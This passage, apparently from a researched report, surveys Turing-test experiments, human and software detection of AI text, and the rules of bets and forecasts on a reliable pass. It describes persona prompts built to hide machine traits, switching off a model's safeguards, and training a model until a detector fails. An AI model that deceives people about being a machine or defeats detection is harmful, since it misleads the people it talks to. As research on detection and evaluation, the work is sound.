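Five minutes gives a judge time for only a few questions, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants from Prolific, who had to play for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. The last column of the table above gives the win rates from the 396 games. GPT-5's 59 percent was only marginally significant after they corrected for the number of statistical tests. The researchers concluded that the models can still pass in substantially longer conversations.

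The language models held up in the longer test if that means not falling below 50 percent, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Llama 3.1 appears to have scored 56 percent at both lengths, but the five-minute figure includes the students, who did not take part in the longer test. Among online participants alone, its win rate fell from 65 to 56 percent and ELIZA's from 27 to 17. Either drop could easily be chance, though their similar size hints at a real effect. GPT-5's 59 percent is also well below the 76 percent that GPT-4.5 scored with online participants, but the change of model may explain some or all of that difference.

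The five-minute games weakly support this. Judges who talked to Llama 3.1 for longer were more accurate, while those who talked to ELIZA for longer were less accurate. But judges could stop whenever they liked, so these patterns don't show how extra time affects accuracy. For example, a judge who quickly recognizes ELIZA as a program will probably end the game early, which makes judges in short games look more accurate.

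*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, gives further evidence on length from a much larger project, with 72,191 tests and 1,916 human judges. The tests are weaker evidence on the present question than their number suggests, because three of the six tasks were visual and most judges did not question anyone. They looked at a finished piece of work, such as a picture caption, and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

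*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study's 2025 preprint, reports results by task. In the conversation task, judges read exchanges of up to 24 messages and called the human speakers human 66 percent of the time and the machines human 53 percent of the time. This 13-point gap, a d′ of about −0.34, matches the one between GPT-4 and real people in Jones and Bergen's second two-party test. The models included GPT-3.5 and Meta's Blenderbot chatbot, and most were old by 2026.

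Blenderbot's results support the idea that judges do better when they can compare a machine with a person. Readers called Blenderbot human 67 percent of the time when it talked to another machine, which was more often than they called people human when two people talked. The figure was 49 percent when Blenderbot talked to a person and readers could compare the two.

Readers were only slightly less likely to mistake a machine for a person as conversations grew longer, and the best language models became easier to identify when the researchers doubled the length to 48 messages.

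Zhang and colleagues also built a phone app for live three-party tests, in which a judge questioned one person and GPT-3.5. The app limited each conversation to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. Judges identified the machine every time, though people reading finished conversations had often failed to. The judges probably did better partly because they could choose the questions, but the machine also had handicaps that have little to do with conversational skill. It sometimes said it was an AI when it refused to discuss a sensitive subject, and its replies still differed from a person's in length and timing, although the researchers had tried to match them.

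They then replaced GPT-3.5 with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a smaller and older model than the one used in San Diego, and switched off its safeguards. Over 188 games, the 28 judges were no longer always right, but their accuracy rose with the number of exchanges, which went up to eight. This is the most direct evidence that further questioning helps to expose a machine, although the model was far from the best available even in 2025.

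The Finnish games were the longest of these tests, at 30 to 100 minutes. But judges asked only about five questions on average, and each participant also had to answer someone else's questions. We can therefore infer little from the near-even result about how a model would do in an hour of continuous questioning.

### Experts, trained judges and old friends

Judges in most of these tests had no training and little reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen gave course credit or a fee for taking part, and the Finnish researchers raffled four gift cards, but neither team paid judges for being right. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests offer rewards, give judges practice with feedback and recruit experts.

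Zhang and colleagues tried two of these in their reading tests. They recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognizing machine answers and not significantly different at recognizing human ones. This looks like real skill, because judges who were only more suspicious would also have called more people machines. The result also qualifies the San Diego finding that self-reported knowledge of language models made no difference. People who say they know a lot about language models may not be experts, and experts may have skills that a survey question doesn't capture.

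Practice helped less. Judges who were told after each trial whether they had been right did slightly better, but the improvement was not significant. They got this feedback on only a few trials, so people might still be able to learn the skill over weeks.

In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, judges have the advantage of knowing the person the machine imitates. The judge chats for up to ten minutes with two players who both claim to be the same friend, and has to pick the real one. All three discuss a set problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the problem, because asking what the friend gave the judge for their last birthday would immediately reveal the real friend.

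People found it hard to tell a friend from an impersonator even when no machine was involved. Thirty students in ten groups of three friends played 30 rounds, with a cash prize for the winners of each, and judges identified the real friend in 17 (57 percent). The true rate could be anywhere from 39 to 73 percent. The prize gave judges a reason to try, but the impersonator was also a friend and knew the target well.

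The researchers then built a machine to imitate the paper's lead author. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, with a prompt containing his answers to a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word account of his life. Before each reply, a search program added the most relevant passages from 434,085 messages in his conversations over more than ten years. Twenty of his friends and colleagues played without knowing a machine was involved.

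When the machine and a human friend both pretended to be the author, judges picked the machine in seven of ten rounds. When it played against the author himself, they picked it in seven of twenty. Neither result is significantly different from chance. The second is compatible with a true win rate from about 18 to 57 percent, so the machine may have been almost as convincing as the author or much less so. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to keep up two conversations at once, while a separate copy of the machine handled each of the machine's conversations.

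The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. They recognized the author's style in the machine's messages but often found it overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting three times. They also thought the messages lacked his character. One judge called the supposed author incompetent and became suspicious when he didn't argue back. Another identified the real author because he mentioned a trip they had taken together to New Orleans. The machine had seen the same exchange but didn't use it.

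When asked afterwards, only six of the twenty judges said they had suspected an AI. The judges were deciding which player was their friend and had no reason to look for a machine, so this was not an ordinary Turing test. A judge who knew that one player was a machine could have concentrated on the repetition and vague answers that several judges noticed.

### The newest models

None of these trials included the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model tested with human judges was ChatGPT 5.2, in Finland. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) describes a recent experiment with AI systems as judges, but it used models from around the middle of 2025. Running a careful study and getting it through peer review can take longer than a model stays on the market. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could use it in a fifteen-minute test, and nobody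 can now rerun the Personal Imitation Game with the original version of Gemini.

There is little evidence that more capable models are better imitators. GPT-4o with a plain prompt did no better than a program from the 1960s. Zhang and colleagues compared how accurately models described pictures with how well their captions passed for human ones, and the two often didn't match. For example, a model called GIT scored higher for its descriptions than one called BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. Large general models were about as hard to detect as older systems built only for captions, or harder, which is some evidence that more capable models imitate better.

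A new model also has little room to improve in five-minute games with a persona, because models from 2024 and 2025 already win at least 50 percent of them with most judges. Progress would be easier to see in conditions where those models did worse, such as with a plain prompt or with judges who share a campus with the human witness. A model that won half its games with only the plain prompt and the San Diego students as judges would be a clear advance on GPT-4.5, even though its win rate would be lower than GPT-4.5's 73 percent.

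## Whether the machine is humanlike or the judge is weak

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a person because the machine's words contain no signs that set them apart from a person's, or because the judges don't use the signs that are there. Zhao and colleagues call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout. Either can produce a win rate of 50 percent, but a better judge could identify the same machine only if the failure is one of readout.

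Encoding fails completely if every possible reply is as likely to come from the machine as from a person in the same conversation. An ideal judge would calculate how much more likely each witness's replies were to come from a person than from the machine, and pick the witness with the higher ratio. If every ratio is exactly one, even this judge can only guess. No experiment can prove that every ratio is one, because nobody can list all the possible replies. Even if a thousand judges fail, the text may still contain signs of which witness is the machine, and a single judge who succeeds consistently would show that it does.

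### Written answers to short stories

Zhao and colleagues looked for both kinds of failure in the same texts. They used the Strange Stories test, which psychologists designed to measure how well people understand what others are thinking. Each story involves something like a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about a character's thoughts or behaviour. They collected answers to eight stories from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5. They kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify the writer from a mistake about the story, and paired each machine answer with a human one. This gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5.

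The researchers recruited 3,824 people online, and each judged a single pair. Half had to pick the human's answer and half the machine's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged the pairs that contained their own answers.

To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on 12 features, including length, punctuation, typing errors and needless repetition. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights each feature and adds up the weighted differences between the two answers. It identified the human's answer with 98.3 percent accuracy against GPT-4 and 92.5 percent against GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 did, but its answers still contained plenty of signs that a machine had written them.

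People missed many of them. The table gives each judge's d′, with an estimate of the percentage of correct verdicts in brackets.

| Judge | Machine's answers by | Told to pick the machine's answer | Told to pick the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (about 77%) | 1.10 (about 73%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (about 66%) | 0.27 (about 56%) |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (about 91%) | 2.01 (about 90%) |

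The percentages are rough because the paper reports only d′. The researchers calculated d′ separately for each pair from eight verdicts, with a standard correction for perfect scores that limits it to about 2.56. They also left out the √2 in the earlier formula for forced choices, so their values are higher than that formula gives for the same win rates.

People did little better than chance at picking the human's answer over GPT-5's. GPT-5 was right about nine times in ten with the same pairs, so people did poorly mostly because they missed differences that were present in the answers. Comparing people with the regression is less fair, because the researchers fitted it to pairs with known answers, while people made one judgment with no practice. GPT-5 had no labelled examples either, though it had probably seen a great deal of machine-written text in training.

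To find out which features people relied on, the researchers fitted a second regression to predict the judges' choices and compared its weights with those that actually separated human from machine text. A score of 1 means that a judge weighted the features in the right proportions and direction, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that the direction was completely reversed. People scored 0.70 to 0.78 with GPT-4's answers but only 0.35 to 0.62 with GPT-5's. GPT-5 scored 0.92 as a judge.

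Length explains much of the decline. Judges had rightly taken GPT-4's longer answers as a sign of a machine. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but many judges still went by length and paid too little attention to the denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these judges were using rules of thumb suited to older models. Frequent chatbot users relied on the more useful signs when picking out GPT-5's answer, which supports this explanation.

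GPT-5's explanations would be a poor guide to its skill as a judge. They named many of the features that affected its verdicts but often got their direction wrong. For example, GPT-5 said that more detail was a sign of a machine, but more detail actually made it more likely to choose "person". People's explanations matched their choices better, although their choices were worse than GPT-5's.

These results come from single written answers to eight stories, not conversations, so the judges couldn't ask questions. Nobody had told the models to pass for human either, which probably made the judges' task much easier. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's study included instructions never to end a sentence with a full stop and to leave out apostrophes. Instructions like these could hide the punctuation that gave GPT-5 away.

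### Transcripts of real Turing tests

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to conversations. It gave language models and other software 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and asked which witness in each pair was human. The original judges had made the same choice, but they had been able to question the witnesses.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had the persona | Machine had no persona |
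|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, witness's messages only | 89% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 58% | 93% |
| Original human judges | 55% | 40% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | – | – |

GPTZero is a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models. It did better than every other judge, and Hager and colleagues report that the persona made little difference to its performance. The transcripts therefore contained signs of their origin even in games where people picked the machine more often than the human. As with the stories, people failed to detect those signs.

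Another check supports this conclusion. The researchers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on some of the transcripts with the correct answers attached, and it was right about 78 percent of the rest. A simpler program that only counted the witnesses' words did no better than chance, so a few favourite words don't explain DistilBERT's result. But DistilBERT also read the human judge's messages, and might have learned something from how the judge reacted.

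Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were excellent judges when the machine had no persona, but only modestly better than chance when it had one. The persona hid much of what these models and people look for, but not the patterns that GPTZero uses. However, GPTZero was right in only 59 percent of the pairs with ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. ELIZA is obviously a machine but doesn't write like a language model, so a detector that relies only on patterns typical of language models can miss it.

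These scores may overstate how well the software judges. Hager and colleagues point out that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on text from those models. The transcripts had also been public since 2025, so a newer model could have been trained on some of them too. Nobody has yet shown that today's models would judge as well in live conversations with witnesses of their own generation.

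### Why a forecast has to name the judges

A pass rate depends on the judges as well as the machine. In the 271 pairs where the machine had the persona, the original judges took it for the human about 60 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6, judging the same conversations, did so about 41 percent of the time. Under the lenient 42-win rule, the machine would pass almost every 100-game test with the original judges, but a little under half of them with Claude Opus 4.6.

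Changing the human judges can also have a large effect. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* compared judges who had questioned the witnesses in a two-party test with people who only read the transcripts. The questioners were right 65 percent of the time, and the readers were right 49 percent of the time. The questioners judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 51 percent of its conversations, while the readers did so in 78 percent. The two groups came from different populations, so the lack of live questioning may not explain the whole difference.

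In the story experiment, people were about ten percentage points more accurate with GPT-5's answers when told to pick the machine's answer than when told to pick the human's, even though each pair contained one of each and so either instruction should have led to the same choice. Organisers of a three-party Turing test normally ask judges to pick the human, so they could make the test harder to pass by asking judges to pick the machine instead.

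A rising pass rate therefore doesn't by itself show that machines are becoming more humanlike. The rate might rise because judges keep using rules of thumb that no longer work on newer models, or because the organisers recruited less attentive judges. It could also fall while the machine stays the same, if the public learns what to look for. A forecaster who expects a 99 percent pass rate by some year is also predicting how good the judges will be that year.

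Organisers could separate the two effects by including the same older language model in every trial. If its win rate fell from one year to the next under otherwise similar conditions, the judges must have improved. ELIZA is too unlike modern systems to show whether judges have become better at spotting them. The reference model should be one that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1, so that it stays available.

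### Whether people learn to detect AI

The best evidence that people can learn to spot AI-generated text comes from reading tasks. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who were told after every pair whether they were right averaged 65 percent correct, compared with 55 percent for those told only at the end.

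The group with feedback improved with each pair they judged. Their odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent per pair, which more than doubles the odds over the whole session. The group without feedback did not improve. Its members were least accurate when they were most confident, and a few were wrong so consistently that they must have been using a bad rule. Milička and colleagues did not tell anyone what to look for, so participants had to discover which of their assumptions were false.

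This is a better result than earlier training produced. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a study in which brief instruction before the task raised people's accuracy with text from GPT-3 only to about 55 percent. Milička and colleagues note that only the version with worked examples helped significantly. Immediate feedback on many cases may work better than advice, which would also explain why the few trials with feedback in Zhang and colleagues' reading tests made so little difference.

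Evidence from live conversation is mixed on whether judges improve with practice. In the public two-party test reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, judges became more accurate as they played more games. One GPT-4 witness passed for human in 43 percent of judges' first games but 31 percent of all games. Practice may not be the only reason, because players chose how many games to play and the researchers released the witnesses in batches. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the preprint of the five-minute study, reports a practice effect among the online participants but not among the students. Participants judged four games each, which is probably too few to learn much.

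Long experience seems to matter more. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five people who regularly wrote or edited with language models. They read 300 articles, half of them written by machines, without feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about one article. Four people who did not use language models for writing were close to chance on the first 60 articles, though they were nearly as confident.

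Voting accounts for part of this success. If five judges are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99 percent of the time. A panel could therefore expose a machine that often fools each of its members, so forecasters should state whether the judges vote.

The individual results also show how quickly a reader's skill at spotting machine writing can fail. One of the five readers caught at least 87 percent of the machine-written articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17 percent after Russell and colleagues switched to a newer model, o1-pro. When they instructed o1-pro to write more like a human, this reader caught none, having relied too much on informality as a sign of a human writer. The other four readers adapted well.

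Expertise in the subject of a text is no substitute for experience with AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on detecting AI writing, describes spine surgeons who couldn't tell which applicants' personal statements were machine-written, and university lecturers who correctly identified 57 percent of machine-written academic passages and 64 percent of human ones. Organisers who want expert judges should look for people who have read a lot of machine-written text, not just for professors.

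Skilled readers of articles might still do badly in a Turing test, because an article of several hundred words contains far more evidence than a chat in which the persona prompt required most messages to be under five words. A judge in a conversation can ask for more evidence, though. Practice with feedback would probably improve judges in live tests, but nobody has yet trained a group for weeks and measured how far a current model's win rate falls.

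### Whether a judge may use software

If detectors can find signs that people miss, a judge could paste each witness's messages into one and rely on the result. A machine that passed only because judges lacked a free or cheap tool would not be a very impressive imitation. Anyone worried about fraud would also want to know whether a person with ordinary tools could expose the machine, since many potential victims have them.

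The argument against letting judges use detection software is that the test is meant to assess intelligence. Turing had the witnesses type so that their voices would not decide the game. How often a witness uses punctuation is arguably much like its voice, because it can reveal a machine without revealing anything about its intelligence. A machine could discuss any subject as well as a person and still lose every game to a detector that recognises its style. But the same objection applies to many cues that unaided judges use, such as slang and missing commas, and nobody proposes to forbid those.

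Detection software would not settle the contest permanently, either. In Russell and colleagues' study, GPTZero identified every article by GPT-4o but only 47 percent of those by o1-pro when the researchers had told it to write more like a person. The panel of five identified all of the o1-pro articles. The persona in the transcripts had no such effect on GPTZero, perhaps because Jones and Bergen had chosen it for its success with people. A developer could instead run a machine's replies through a detector and train the machine until the detector failed.

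A sensible test would allow software but report those results separately. The usual claim that a machine passes the Turing test is about people who question it and judge for themselves, so unaided judges should decide it, preferably after practice with feedback. A pass against judges with software would be stronger evidence that encoding had failed. A forecast that doesn't specify the kind of judge could be right for one kind and wrong for the other in the same year.

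## Longer and harder tests that would show a reliable pass

Anyone who bets on the Turing test has to fix the conditions in advance, including who the judges are and how long they have. The best-known rules give judges two hours with each witness, compared with five or fifteen minutes in most published trials. These tests would be much harder for a machine than a short chat, but a single pass under any of these rules would not show that the machine passes 99 percent of the time.

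### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bets that one will. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

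*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of Kapor and Kurzweil's bet. A committee of three runs the test. Kapor and Kurzweil each take a seat or name someone else to, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human foils whom the judges don't know. Each judge exchanges instant messages with the computer and all three foils, for two hours each. The interviews take eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all, six of them with the computer. The foils and the computer may invent life stories.

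To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two or more of the foils.

The committee doesn't have to choose expert judges or pay them for being right. The judges must be human, and the rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through an external computer. Read strictly, this would stop a judge from using detection software.

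According to the terms of Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can settle the bet. This rules out published studies, whatever their results. Kurzweil didn't claim victory when the program Eugene Goostman made the news in 2014. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found it lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

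### How often a machine would pass the bet's test

Suppose each judge independently calls the computer human with probability p. All three do so with probability p³, and exactly two do so with probability 3p²(1 − p). The chance of convincing at least two is the sum:

3p² − 2p³

A computer that convinces each judge 73 percent of the time (p = 0.73) convinces the panel 82 percent of the time. To convince the panel 99 percent of the time, it needs a p of about 0.94. The panel magnifies a machine's strength or weakness, so one that convinces each judge 30 percent of the time convinces the panel 22 percent of the time.

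GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate doesn't mean it would convince 82 percent of such panels. Its judges had to choose between two witnesses after five minutes, while a judge in the bet gives a separate verdict on each of four candidates and could call them all human.

The three verdicts are also unlikely to be independent. All the judges question the same computer and compare it with the same foils, so if it forgets what it said an hour earlier, any of them might notice. The committee might also choose three people who think alike. Suppose the computer convinces each judge 99 percent of the time in nine trials out of ten, but only 49 percent of the time in the tenth, because that panel knows a weakness. Its average is still 94 percent, but it convinces about 95 percent of panels, compared with 99 percent if the verdicts were independent. If the three judges always agreed, it would convince 94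 percent of panels.

The ranking condition is harder to meet. A computer always meets it if at least two judges rank it among their two most human candidates. A perfect imitation has a 50 percent chance of ranking in any one judge's top two, and therefore the same chance of doing so with at least two judges. Some ties between median ranks also count in its favour, which raises its chance of meeting the condition to 9/16, or about 56 percent. If each judge identifies the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, any computer that meets the ranking condition will also have convinced at least two judges, so a perfect imitation's chance of passing the whole trial is also about 56 percent.

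For a machine to pass 99 percent of these trials, each judge would have to rank it in the top two about 94 percent of the time. Judges would then be finding it more convincingly human than the real people, as they do when a machine wins 99 percent of three-party tests.

The rules also don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass in a test session, which consists of at least three. With three trials, a perfect imitation would pass all of them about 18 percent of the time, at least two 59 percent of the time and at least one 92 percent of the time. The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing how many passes to require. Kapor and Kurzweil can still agree to change a rule that proves inconsistent, unfair or impossible to carry out.

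Even a clear win for Kurzweil would be weak evidence of reliability. By the earlier calculation, showing a 99 percent pass rate takes at least 299 trials without a failure, or 7,176 hours of interviews.

### A long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, describes a test with much stronger judges in *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). It defines the three adjectives as follows:

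- **Long:** the machine communicates with the judges for at least two hours without a break.
- **Informed:** every judge and every human witness has an expert understanding of current AI systems and the ways they fail.
- **Adversarial:** the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human. They all understand that they fail together if the machine passes.

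The test can use any format or medium that allows conversation in ordinary language. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20 percent of the human witnesses.

That threshold is low. With five human witnesses, the machine only has to seem more human than one of them to half the judges. It could therefore pass even if judges picked it out half the time, three times the one-in-six rate expected from guessing. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, a machine on this borderline would win only about 21 percent of three-party games, while ELIZA won 23 percent of its five-minute games. ELIZA would still fail a two-hour test with expert judges, which suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from the judges rather than the pass mark.

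The standard also depends on the number of human witnesses. With only one, half the judges must rate the machine above that person, which is the ordinary three-party standard of 50 percent. Organisers could make the test much easier by adding four more people as witnesses.

The low threshold has the advantage that good machines would rarely fail by bad luck, and less often than in the bet. With ten independent judges and five human witnesses, a perfect imitation would pass about 99.8 percent of the time. With a large panel, a test could fix the number of witnesses and set a stricter limit on how often judges may identify the machine, and still keep most of this advantage.

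Metaculus will settle the question on the date of the first credible document reporting a pass. One success in one test is compatible with a true pass rate as low as 5 percent. The first success may also come after many failures by other teams. If ten teams each test a machine that passes 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one team gets a pass is 65 percent. The administrators may reject a test that involved cheating or conflicts of interest, but the criteria don't require them to count failed attempts.

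### Turing tests within the general-AI questions

Two other Metaculus questions ask when a general AI system will arrive, and both include a Turing test among four requirements. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, which the site now describes as a question about "weakly general" AI. A typical college-educated person should find all four tasks easy:

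- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

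The Turing test is now the vaguest of these requirements. It relies on the standard for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, which the organisers offered for a convincing performance in text alone but never awarded. Metaculus closed a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, as "Ambiguous". For the general-AI question, a confident and credible statement by the developers can replace a demonstration. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority vote, so the answer could depend on how those three people interpret the medal's standard.

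The harder question concerns the first "general AI system". Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves a March 2026 copy of the criteria, describes a two-hour test in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges are told to expose the machine and to ask difficult questions that favour people. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic equipment.

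The other requirements concern knowledge and programming. Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI* summarises the knowledge requirement as an average of 90 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75 percent in each subject. It summarises the programming requirement as 90 percent on the first try on APPS, a set of programming problems.

Both questions require a single unified system to do everything. Metaculus explains that such a system could, for example, describe its reasoning on an exam problem, which a bundle of separate specialist programs could not. A forecast for either question therefore gives the date when AI will achieve the last of four abilities. If robotics takes the longest, that date could be years after the first pass of the Turing test.

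The harder question also uses "reliably" oddly, since the system must reliably pass the two-hour test, but one well-designed demonstration is enough to prove that it does.

| Test | Length | Judges | Instructions and incentives | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Two hours for each judge with each candidate | Three, with no expertise required | Foils and computer respond as humanly as possible | Two of three judges, plus the ranking condition |
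| Long, informed, adversarial | At least two hours | AI experts, any number | Judges and human witnesses fail together if the machine passes | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the human witnesses |
| "Weakly general" AI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Loebner silver standard, plus three other tasks |
| First general AI | Two hours | No expertise required | Judges ask hard questions that favour people | One good demonstration, plus three other tasks |

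No test in the table includes a payment for correct verdicts. The experts in the long, informed test have the clearest reason to try hard, but only because the organisers tell them that they fail if the machine succeeds.

### What the extra conditions test

A two-hour conversation tests whether the machine stays consistent and whether it can learn. A judge can return to a story from ninety minutes earlier and ask for a detail that should follow from it. The judge can also invent a game, teach it to the witness and see whether the witness remembers the rules an hour later. A five-minute test in which the machine sends four messages barely tests either consistency or learning.

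The bet's panel makes the long interviews somewhat less demanding, because the machine can still pass if one judge catches it. If an interview without slips always convinces a judge and one with a slip never does, the machine can slip in about one message in 1,450 and still convince 99 percent of panels, compared with one in 8,756 in the earlier calculation for a single two-hour conversation.

Expert judges test for weaknesses in the machine that ordinary people don't know about. One player of the public online version of Jones and Bergen's test asked both witnesses how many words his question contained, and then whether they were sure. The machine said eight, claimed to have recounted, and said eight again. The person correctly said nine and seemed annoyed to be challenged. A newer model might count correctly, so expert judges need to know the weaknesses of current models.

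Expert human witnesses would also make the test harder for a machine to pass. In most trials, the human witnesses had no special knowledge of how to prove they were human, and some lost to ELIZA. A witness who knows what current models do badly can deliberately do it well, without waiting for the judge to ask.

Paying judges for correct answers would test whether they failed because they didn't try. In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a "high quality" Turing test, one trader objects that judges should never pick the machine as the human more than half the time, since they could do better by choosing at random. This is true only of judges who know their own poor record, which Jones and Bergen's did not. GPT-4.5's 73 percent win rate would be much more impressive if it held against judges who saw their results and earned money for being right.

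An adversarial test can also expose a machine for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A judge might ask for something the developer has trained the model to refuse, and recognise the standard refusal. People also refuse many requests, but usually in different words. Organisers could forbid such requests or switch off the model's safeguards, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama 3. Otherwise, a machine may fail mainly because of its developer's policies.

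Adding images and audio to the test would restore some of what Turing removed by having the witnesses type. If a judge asks for a photograph of the witness's desk and later for another from a different angle, the machine has to produce two pictures of the same imaginary desk. Its voice also has to stay the same across recordings. A judge could also send visual puzzles, such as those in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark on which people did far better than the best models in 2025. Judges would need new puzzles each time, because models improve quickly on a type of puzzle once developers start working on it.

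### Passing as a remote colleague

Some people who debate when general AI will arrive have proposed a still longer test, in which the machine works remotely in an office job and has to pass as human for about three months. It talks to its colleagues by email and a messaging service such as Slack. It would have to learn how the office works, keep its promises, deal with changes of plan and finish projects that take weeks, and a machine that is good at conversation might be unable to do any of this.

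If the machine sent 30 messages on each of 65 working days, it would send 1,950 in all. To have a 99 percent chance of sending them all without a telltale slip, it could average no more than about one slip per 194,000 messages.

But colleagues who suspect nothing may overlook a slip or explain it away, as some judges seem to have done in the Personal Imitation Game. A three-month test with unsuspecting colleagues could therefore be easier to pass than a two-hour test with a hostile expert. A fair version of the workplace test would warn staff that some new remote colleagues were machines, and compare how often they suspected the machines and the new human employees.

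In an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes his "economic Turing test", in which an employer takes on a worker for a trial of one or three months. If the employer then decides to hire the worker, and it turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that job. The test measures competence more than resemblance to a person, since an employer may happily keep someone whose messages sound a little strange.

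### Tests of work without imitation

*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't require the machine to imitate a human. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls it the Turing-AGI Test. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work that the subject hasn't seen in advance. For example, the subject might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

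Ng argues that the original test rewards the wrong skill, since programs in the Loebner Prize benefited from imitating typing errors. He would still let the judge choose the questions, because developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any published set of tasks.

The results of one such published set, OpenAI's GDPval, support him. It consists of realistic tasks from many occupations, which hundreds of experts helped to write. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. This shows that success on a fixed list of tasks is not enough to establish that the models could do the jobs. It doesn't prove that they couldn't, because companies can be slow to adopt even a very capable system.

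In his proposal, Ng doesn't specify how many jobs the machine has to do, or how far it can fall short of a person and still count as doing a job "as well as" they do. Success at a call centre would cover only one occupation, so a judge testing general ability would have to choose many different ones. Each test might take days, so demonstrating a pass rate of 99 percent would take a very large amount of testing time.

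A real job can also reveal failures that don't show up in a short task. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its office for about a month. The company concluded that "we would not hire Claudius" because it made too many mistakes, though most seemed fixable. The model is now old, so the trial is a better guide to how to run such a test than to what current systems can do.

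Some work can be tested without a judge. Metaculus lists a question on whether an AI can make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000, alongside Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which is about the Kapor–Kurzweil bet. The result would be easy to check, but it would depend partly on luck and on the market, and most people would fail too. A machine could also succeed while telling every customer that it was an AI, which would make it fail a Turing test.

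## Forecasts of when a reliable pass will come

Most public forecasts are about when a machine will first pass a demanding Turing test, not when one will pass 99 percent of the time. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus thought the first pass of the long, informed, adversarial test was as likely to come before May 2029 as after it. A machine that passes 99 percent of such tests would almost certainly pass its first one, so a reliable pass should come no earlier than the first pass, and probably later. It may never come if nobody prepares a machine for the test and pays to run it.

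### How earlier predictions turned out

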